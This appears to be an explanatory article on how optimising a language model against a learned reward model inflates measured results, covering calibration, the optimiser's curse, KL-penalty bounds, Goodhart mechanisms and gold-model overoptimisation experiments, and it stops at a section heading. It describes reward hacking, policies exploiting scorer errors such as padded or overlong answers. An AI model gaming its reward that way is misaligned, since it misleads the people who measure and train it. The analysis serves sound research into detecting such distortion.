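# Measuring the bias that a learned reward model adds to AI training results

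## What does it mean for a learned reward model to distort a measured result?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number predicting how much people would like the response. Developers of language models use reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive, while a reward model can rate millions of responses cheaply. During training, the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Afterwards, people often use the reward model's scores to measure how well the training worked.

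Every reward model scores some responses too high or too low. If these errors tend in one direction on the responses of the model being tested, they distort the result by creating a gap between the average score and the average quality. Averaging over more responses does not remove this gap.

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a *policy* $\pi$, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before optimisation against the reward model.

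### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers the second answer. The record contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but no numerical score for either answer.

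The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such records into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. To fit the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust it to minimise

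$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. This is ordinary logistic regression, with differences between responses as the input.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that Bradley-Terry models remain the default. Some leading developers have moved to other scorers. DeepSeek-V4 uses a generative reward model guided by a rubric, and Kimi K2 and K3 use judges that compare responses against rubrics. The definition of distortion below needs only a number for each response, so it also covers language-model judges that return one.

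### What training does with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-n*, which draws $n$ responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy's parameters don't change, but the responses that reach the user follow a different distribution. The usual measure of this shift is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses from the new policy. For best-of-n it is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, a bound that Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) quote in *Helping or Herding?*. Best-of-16 therefore shifts the distribution by at most about 1.8 nats.

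Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The standard objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\beta > 0$ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective has an exact solution, the policy $\pi^*$ for which

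$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response becomes more or less likely in proportion to the exponential of its score. The formula makes no distinction between a score that is high because the response is good and one that is high by mistake. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, the penalty limits the damage from such mistakes without correcting any of them.

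### Why raw scores have no unit

Adding 5 to every score that a fitted reward model gives on half of the prompts raises the average score by 2.5. This changes none of the predicted preferences, because both responses in each comparison share a prompt and the added constant cancels. We therefore cannot distinguish the original reward model from the altered one with comparisons of this kind, however many we collect.

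This hardly matters for training. In the exact solution above, adding a constant $C(x)$ to the reward multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels, so Rafailov and colleagues can treat all reward functions that differ by a function of the prompt as equivalent. Best-of-n allows even more variation, since any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the winner unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that an ambiguity in the reward is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the question at hand. Those reward functions usually give the same optimal policy, but they give different average rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement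 device".

The size of a reward-model score gap also reflects annotator consistency as well as response quality. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons reveal the size of a gap only through an assumed pattern of annotator mistakes, in which close calls produce more disagreement. If annotators never erred, their choices would reveal the order of the responses but not the size of the gaps between them. If annotators judging the same responses were twice as consistent in the Bradley-Terry sense, the gaps would be twice as large.

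Developers can partly correct for the floating constant. Some earlier work normalised the scores to average zero on each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take medians across several reward models, which is meaningless when the scores have different zero points, so they added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Comparisons across prompts would tie the constants together, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical requirement that both responses answer the same prompt. These methods give the scores a common zero but don't turn them into the percentage of answers that a careful reader would accept.

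### Calibration to an outcome scale

Calibrating the score requires a different kind of label. Researchers first choose a true outcome $Y$ that the score stands for, such as a careful human rating between 0 and 1 or whether an answer is correct. They then measure $Y$ on a sample of responses and fit a curve from the raw score to the average of $Y$. The value of the curve is the calibrated score, $f$.

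*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the raw score rises. With this method, the average calibrated score on the labelled sample exactly equals the average outcome there. The paper also offers a version that takes response length as a second input, since judges often favour long answers regardless of quality. Agnihotri and Kapoor fit a two-parameter S-shaped curve to 1,024 labelled answers.

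Skipping the step can produce badly wrong numbers. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the sigmoid function to the raw score of a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs and read the result as a probability of being correct. The result was 0.90, but the true rate was 0.47. The reward model's own training could not have revealed a fault in it, because Bradley-Terry gives a meaning only to $\sigma$ of a difference between two scores, not to $\sigma$ of a single score.

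The prompt constant can also make calibration worse. A raw score of 2 may indicate an excellent response to one prompt and a poor response to another, but a single calibration curve assigns both the same outcome. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) notes that any non-linear transformation of the score has the same problem. It subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt before applying the transformation.

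### The definition

With $f$ and $Y$ on one scale, fix a set of prompts and let $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ be the average over those prompts and over the policy's responses to them. The true value of a policy is

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[Y],$$

and the distortion is

$$B(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[f - Y].$$

A positive $B$ means that the average score overstates the policy's true value. Landesberg and Narayan use the residual $Y - f$, which is the true outcome minus the calibrated score for one response. They prove the same identity with the sign reversed, so the true value minus the average score equals the mean residual under that policy.

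Suppose the mean calibrated score and the mean outcome are both 0.60 under the reference policy. After training, the mean score is 0.80 and the mean outcome is 0.65.

| Policy | Mean calibrated score | Mean true outcome | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Trained | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Change | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The reported gain is 0.20 and the true gain is 0.05, so three quarters of the reported gain is distortion. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses $\Delta(r, r')$ for the gain in reward $r'$ after training on reward $r$. In this notation, the reported gain is $\Delta(r, f)$ and the true gain is $\Delta(r, Y)$.

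The reference row looks like proof that the calibration was sound, and in a sense it was. Here is one way for the numbers to arise. Suppose that responses come in three kinds, and that the reward model cannot tell the solid ones from the padded ones:

| Kind of response | Calibrated score | Mean true outcome | Per 100, reference | Per 100, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 75 | 25 |
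| Solid | 0.90 | 1.00 | 20 | 30 |
| Padded | 0.90 | 0.50 | 5 | 45 |

Under the reference policy, calibration is perfect at every score. Responses that score 0.90 have an average outcome of 0.90, because solid ones outnumber padded ones four to one. Training then produces many more high-scoring responses, most of them padded, and the average outcome among responses that score 0.90 drops to 0.70. The reward model, the calibration curve and the prompts are unchanged.

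### A property of the pair

So $B$ depends on both the reward model and the policy. "This reward model has a bias of 0.15" is incomplete without the policy for which the bias was measured.

Landesberg and Narayan measured this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, gave the scores, and GPT-5 ratings stood in for the true outcome. They fitted the calibration on responses from one policy, Llama 3.3 70B, and then checked the mean residual on four others that had answered the same prompts. The mean residual was indistinguishable from zero for a rerun of the same model, for a larger Llama model and for the original model with a different system prompt. For a policy instructed to give poor, confusing answers, the calibrated score was too high by 0.31.

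The choice of prompts also affects the bias. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a small language model on mathematics problems with their own calibrated judge as the reward, and recorded whether each answer was actually correct. On the ordinary training set, the judge's average score was slightly below the true accuracy throughout, with $B$ between −0.04 and −0.06. In a separate run with the same judge and calibration, on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge's mean probability of correctness was 0.28 and the true accuracy was 0.17, so the judge overstated accuracy with a $B$ of 0.11.

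Replacing the reward model with another of similar accuracy can also change the result. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds and had nearly identical accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they ranked different responses first more than half the time.

### What distortion is not

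Increasing the sample size reduces random error but not distortion. In the worked example, scoring 10,000 responses from the trained policy gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.797 to 0.803 for the mean score, but the true value is 0.65. The interval is correct for the average score but useless as an estimate of quality. Landesberg and Narayan found this problem with uncalibrated judge scores, where nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. Individual residuals can also be large while $B$ is zero, if overrated and underrated responses cancel. We can therefore infer little from a small $B$ about any single response or subgroup of prompts.

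Low ranking accuracy is also a separate fault from distortion. Most reward-model benchmarks report accuracy, the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. As Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Adding 0.15 to every calibrated score leaves accuracy unchanged but raises $B$ by 0.15 for every policy. Conversely, a scorer that returns 0.60 for everything has no distortion under the reference policy but cannot rank at all. The first case occurred in the hard-mathematics run, where the judge would score a random correct answer above a random wrong one 89% of the time, but its average score was still 0.11 too high. Razin and colleagues add that benchmark accuracy may mislead even about ranking, because the benchmark's responses come from models other than the one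 being trained.

### Three questions, three kinds of evidence

For any two policies the definitions give

$$\text{reported gain} = \text{true gain} + B(\pi_{\text{new}}) - B(\pi_{\text{old}}),$$

and how much of this equation matters depends on what one wants to know.

When the question is which policy is better, only the sign of the true gain matters, so a badly distorted score can still rank the policies correctly. This happens in the worked example, and it happened with the unhelpful Arena policy, which came last even with 0.31 of undeserved credit. But suppose a rival policy has a mean score and a mean outcome of 0.70. The trained policy has a higher mean score, 0.80, even though the rival has the better mean outcome. Trusting a ranking requires evidence that the policies differ less in distortion than in quality. Direct human comparisons of their responses can also show which policy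 is better, without a reward model.

Comparisons cannot establish how good a single policy is. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of a response that opens with a refusal and then supplies malicious instructions anyway. This response may well win a comparison against one that supplies them directly, but it is still unsafe. Measuring a policy's absolute level requires $B(\pi)$ to be zero or known for that policy, which means obtaining true outcomes for a sample of its own responses. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy as a check.

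When a reward model is used to measure how much training improved a policy, any distortion common to the reference and trained policies cancels. In the run on ordinary mathematics problems, the judge understated accuracy by four to six points at every stage, so it could misstate the improvement by at most two points. In the worked example, nothing cancelled, because calibration on the reference policy's responses had set $B(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to zero. The reported gain therefore included all of the trained policy's distortion. Optimisation against the score tends to increase $B$, by an amount that cannot be measured from labels on the reference policy's responses alone.

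## Why does optimising against a reward model enlarge its error?

People who pick the option with the highest estimate tend to get less than they expected. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimiser's curse. Their paper, *The Optimizer's Curse*, proves that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1 and picks the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst is disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2. Real differences between the options weaken the effect, because the best option then often has the highest estimate. In a published correction to their figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) give an average disappointment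 of 0.54 when the three true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart.

The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which on average equals that option's true value. No option is worth more than the truly best one, so the winning estimate is on average at least as high as the winner's true value, whatever the distribution of the errors.

A reward model's scores are estimates, and best-of-n picks the response with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and overpays.

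### Best-of-n with normal errors

A response's score is $f = Y + \varepsilon$, where $Y$ is its true outcome and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error, the residual with its sign reversed. The distortion $B$ is the average of $\varepsilon$. Suppose that, among the reference policy's responses to a prompt, $Y$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and both standard normal.

The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages about 1.77, so the highest of 16 scores averages about 2.50. Since $Y$ and $\varepsilon$ have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, each accounts for half of that on average. The true value of the chosen response therefore averages about 1.25.

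| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Mean score | Mean true outcome | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The rows differ only in the amount of selection. The reward model is the same in all of them, and its average error on the reference policy's responses is zero.

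The second column gives the KL divergence, which here equals the best-of-n bound quoted earlier, $\log n - (n-1)/n$. We can derive this by replacing each score with its quantile $u$, the share of reference responses that score lower. The quantile of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1, while the highest of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. Under that density, the KL divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, which gives the formula.

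The derivation assumes that no two responses tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that with ties the formula can greatly overstate the divergence. If a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the true KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as $n$ increases. For long text the formula is usually close, because $n$ draws rarely contain the same response twice.

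Robotics researchers have seen the same selection effect. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. It finds that as the number of candidates $n$ grows, selection increasingly favours those with overoptimistic scores. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked, helped only modestly. No single degree of randomness gave the best results for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error.

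### Training with a KL penalty

The reinforcement learning objective has an effect similar to picking the highest-scoring response from a list. Its exact solution multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(f/\beta)$ and rescales. Since $f = Y + \varepsilon$, this weight is the product of $\exp(Y/\beta)$ and $\exp(\varepsilon/\beta)$. If the error is independent of the true outcome within a prompt, training reweights the error distribution by $\exp(\varepsilon/\beta)$ alone.

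For a normal error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, completing the square gives

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}\Big) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\varepsilon - \sigma^2/\beta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The error is still normal with the same variance, but its mean has moved from zero to $\sigma^2/\beta$. So

$$B(\pi^*) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}.$$

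If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the penalty is $\beta = 0.5$, the distortion is $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$. Halving the penalty doubles the distortion, and halving the error's standard deviation cuts it to a quarter. Only variation between responses to the same prompt matters, because an error they all share cancels, like the prompt constant described earlier.

The true outcome moves by the same rule. If it is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, its mean rises by $1/0.5 = 2$. The score therefore rises by 2.5, of which 2 is real improvement, and the policy moves 2.5 nats from the reference policy.

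A more general formula covers errors that are neither normal nor independent. As $1/\beta$ increases, the mean of any quantity $g$ under the exact solution changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_\pi(g, f),$$

its covariance with the score among the current policy's responses to the prompt. Setting $g = \varepsilon$ shows that the mean error grows whenever overrated responses tend to have higher scores. With independent errors this always happens, because the error is part of the score.

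A reward model can therefore look accurate on ordinary responses and still mislead training. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that low prediction error under the reference policy does not by itself guarantee that the trained policy will perform well, because weighting responses exponentially by their score can amplify mild errors where the score is high.

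### How far the mean error can move

These calculations assume a particular method of optimisation. A more general bound applies to any policy, however someone trained it, provided that large errors are rare enough under the reference policy. An error is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter $\sigma$ if, for every number $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{t(\varepsilon - \bar\varepsilon)}\big] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2},$$

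where $\bar\varepsilon$ is its mean under the reference policy. In words, its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\varepsilon] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\varepsilon]\big| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this inequality for rewards, and the same argument works for errors. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof of a closely related bound. The proof starts from the entropy inequality, which bounds the mean of any function $h$ under $\pi$ by the KL divergence plus $\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^h]$. Taking $h = t(\varepsilon - \bar\varepsilon)$ with $t > 0$ and dividing by $t$ bounds the upward shift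 by $\mathrm{KL}/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

In the best-of-n example, the bound is 1.92 for $n = 16$ and 3.44 for $n = 1{,}000$, while the actual distortions are 1.25 and 2.29. The bound is higher because it also covers a policy that uses all of its KL divergence to raise the error, whereas best-of-n uses half of it to raise real quality.

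The bound has an older counterpart in statistics. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) studies an analyst who computes many estimates from a dataset and chooses one to report. If each estimate has sub-Gaussian noise with parameter $\sigma$, the average bias of the reported one is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, a measure of how strongly the choice depends on the noise. Picking the largest of $m$ equally good estimates gives $I = \log m$. If the analyst instead chooses using one half of the data and estimates from an independent half, $I = 0$ and there is no selection bias, but splitting the data does not correct systematic errors in a reward model.

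In practice the bound is often too loose to help much. When scores and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, errors lie between −1 and 1, which guarantees only that $\sigma$ is at most 1. With $\sigma = 1$, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible error, at half a nat. Justifying a smaller $\sigma$ requires knowing how the error behaves among rare, high-scoring responses. Best-of-1,000 selects mostly from the top few thousandths of the reference distribution, but 200 labelled reference responses would contain only about one from the top 0.5%.

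The amount of preference data also limits the true gain. Aouad and colleagues model true rewards as independent normal draws, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, of which a share $p$ is relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the true gain cannot exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$, where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the true rewards, no matter how far the policy moves. The score may rise beyond this limit, but the excess is all distortion. The exact limit depends on the independence assumption, which is a strong simplification because real reward models generalise from one response to another.

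### Heavy-tailed errors

The sub-Gaussian condition is essential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines *heavy-tailed* errors, for which the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. It proves that if the score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

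The policy in their proof behaves normally almost all the time and occasionally produces a response with an enormous score. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the mean error by more than 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses also raises the mean by more than 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the error were normal with standard deviation 1, a KL divergence of 0.15 nats would allow the mean to rise by at most 0.55.

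The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of a response's rarity, while the gain in score grows with the size of the error. If errors are normally distributed, that logarithm grows roughly with the square of the error, so the penalty soon exceeds the gain as errors get larger. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, the logarithm grows more slowly than the error itself, so the most extreme errors give the largest gain relative to the penalty.

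If the true outcome is light-tailed, such a policy can barely improve it, because the policy's KL divergence is near zero. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise finds that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines whether excessive optimisation is useless or harmful.

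It is less clear that current reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used the Starling 7B reward model to score 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed score distribution suggests light-tailed errors but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Confining the score to a fixed range rules out unlimited errors, but clipping creates a new error when the true values are extreme, as trading profits can be.

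### Why the true outcome can fall

So far the true outcome has risen more slowly than the score. In overoptimisation, which is worse, the true outcome falls while the score still rises. Independent normal noise cannot cause that fall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the relevant identity. For a normal true outcome and independent normal error, both with mean zero, the average true outcome among responses with score $s$ is

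$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

The fraction is always positive, so higher scores mean better responses on average. Doubling the noise variance in the best-of-n example would lower the fraction from one half to one third, but choosing from more responses would still raise the true reward on average. Gao and colleagues found that true reward rose and then fell, and concluded that something other than this kind of noise was involved.

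The noise case is *regressional Goodhart*, one of four mechanisms in Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. Height predicts ability imperfectly, so the tallest candidates are good players but usually not the best ones. In *extremal Goodhart*, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal were related. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

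A simple example shows how this produces a fall. Let $L$ be the length of an answer, in standard deviations from the average for its prompt, and let it have a standard normal distribution under the reference policy. Suppose the true outcome is $L - (L^2 - 1)/4$, which rises with length up to $L = 2$ and then declines. Under that policy, the best straight-line prediction is $f = L$, which has a correlation of 0.94 with the true outcome and an average error of zero. Training with penalty $\beta$ shifts the mean of $L$ to $1/\beta$.

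| $\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Mean score | Mean true outcome | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 5.00 | −1.25 | 6.25 |

At $\beta = 0.25$ the whole gain has disappeared, and at $\beta = 0.2$ the policy is worse than before training. The distortion grows in proportion to the KL divergence, faster than the sub-Gaussian bound, which grows with its square root. This is possible because the error here involves $L^2$, which has a heavier tail than a normal variable. Mroueh's weaker bound for such errors adds a term proportional to the KL divergence.

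By the covariance formula, the true outcome under the exact solution declines when its covariance with the score becomes negative. This requires the error to fall as the true outcome rises among the policy's current responses, strongly enough to outweigh the true outcome's variance. In the example, this happens once most answers are longer than the ideal length.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true outcome, the true outcome grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. They therefore also attribute overoptimisation to dependence between the error and the true outcome. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality and optimisation still fails. The true outcome is standard normal, and the reward model is exact except on middling responses, whose true outcomes lie between −1 and 1. On those, its error has a standard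 deviation of 2. At very high scores, middling responses with large positive errors outnumber excellent responses, so the average true outcome returns to zero.

Heavy-tailed independent errors can also cause the true outcome to fall. With enough selection, they can bring it from its peak back to its starting level. Selection on the score alone cannot push it below that level, because a better response always has a better chance of passing the same threshold. Gao and colleagues expect extremal effects to be the main reason for the falls they measured. Kwa and colleagues leave open the possibility that the reward models in those experiments had heavy-tailed errors.

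### The Bayesian reply

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate before choosing. A Bayesian analyst combines the noisy estimate with a prior, a distribution of how good the options are likely to be, to get a posterior mean. In the best-of-n example, the posterior mean is half the score. The winner of 16 then has an adjusted score of 1.25, which equals its average true outcome. The adjustment shrinks every score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. If some scores were noisier than others, the adjustment would shrink those more and might change the winner.

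Selection doesn't inflate correct posterior means. If $f$ is the average of $Y$ given everything the selection rule uses, then $Y - f$ averages zero in every group the rule could select. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat and advises readers to "just use Bayes!"

The adjustment depends on an accurate prior. If an analyst assumes that true outcomes have a variance of 4 when it is really 1, they will multiply the scores by 0.8 instead of 0.5 and expect 2.00 from the best of 16, which is still 0.75 too high. The guarantee also holds only on average over all the situations possible under the prior, so a particular reward model, trained once, may still be distorted under the policy optimised against it.

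Calibration on labelled responses applies the same idea in practice by replacing each score with the average outcome at that score. If the calibration is correct for every prompt, neither best-of-n nor the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective creates any distortion, because both choose by score alone and leave the mix of responses at each score unchanged. In the earlier example, the trained policy's mean outcome would have equalled its mean score of 0.80 if training had preserved the ratio of solid to padded responses for each prompt.

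Real training may not preserve that ratio. It adjusts a neural network in small steps and only approximates the exact solution, so it can favour whichever high-scoring behaviour is easier to learn. The calibration curve may also be wrong at scores that the labelled sample barely covers. In the length example, the policy trained with $\beta = 0.25$ produces answers that average four standard deviations above the usual length, a length that the reference policy exceeds about once in 30,000 responses.

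## How large does the distortion grow when a stand-in for the truth is available?

To track the distortion through training, researchers would need careful human ratings for every version of the policy and every reward model they compare. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a second, larger reward model and treated its scores as the truth. Much later work has copied this design.

### The gold-model experiment

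The stand-in, called the *gold reward model*, had 6 billion parameters. A language model wrote pairs of responses to instructions, and the response with the higher gold score always counted as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing and trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

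Raw scores have no natural unit, so Gao and colleagues had to make the proxy and gold scores comparable. They shifted each reward model's scores to average zero under the initial policy and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. They also rescaled each proxy so that its predicted preference probabilities matched the gold model's as closely as possible. They needed this second rescaling because the synthetic labels contained no mistakes, which leaves the size of the gaps between scores undetermined. After these steps, the average proxy score minus the average gold score approximates the distortion $B$, with the gold score in place of the true outcome. This difference starts at zero because both scores average zero under the initial policy.

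One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 picked "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). Best-of-100 picked a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and best-of-30,000 picked an answer about potholes (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). The gold score shows no clear trend on a single question, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

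### Two curves for the true gain

On average, the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted it as a function of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ how soon the rise gives way to a fall. Setting the derivatives to zero locates the peaks:

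| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at $d =$ | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | about 7.4 times that at the peak |

For best-of-n, halving $\beta$ while $\alpha$ stays fixed doubles the highest gain, which then comes at four times the KL divergence.

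Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats of KL divergence. The formula then predicted gold scores well in new runs up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from low to high KL divergence, but the researchers had already seen those data when they chose it. This second formula cannot hold for very small $d$, because its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero. The alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

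Neither formula describes the distortion itself, because that also depends on the proxy score, for which Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory fit. The proxy score did eventually grow roughly in proportion to $d$. If we write it as $\alpha' d$, the distortion for best-of-n is approximately

$$B \approx (\alpha' - \alpha)\,d + \beta d^2.$$

The first term grows with the square root of the KL divergence, like the distortion from independent normal errors. The second grows with the KL divergence itself, as in the example of overlong answers. Gao and colleagues link the two terms to the regressional and extremal effects described earlier.

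Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, and the constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the fall. More preference data also helped, though less predictably. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for one pass over 8,000 different comparisons improved the proxies, but training for four passes over the same 2,000 did not.

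Gao and colleagues tested policies of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that size had surprisingly little effect on the distortion. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

### Why KL divergence does not compare methods

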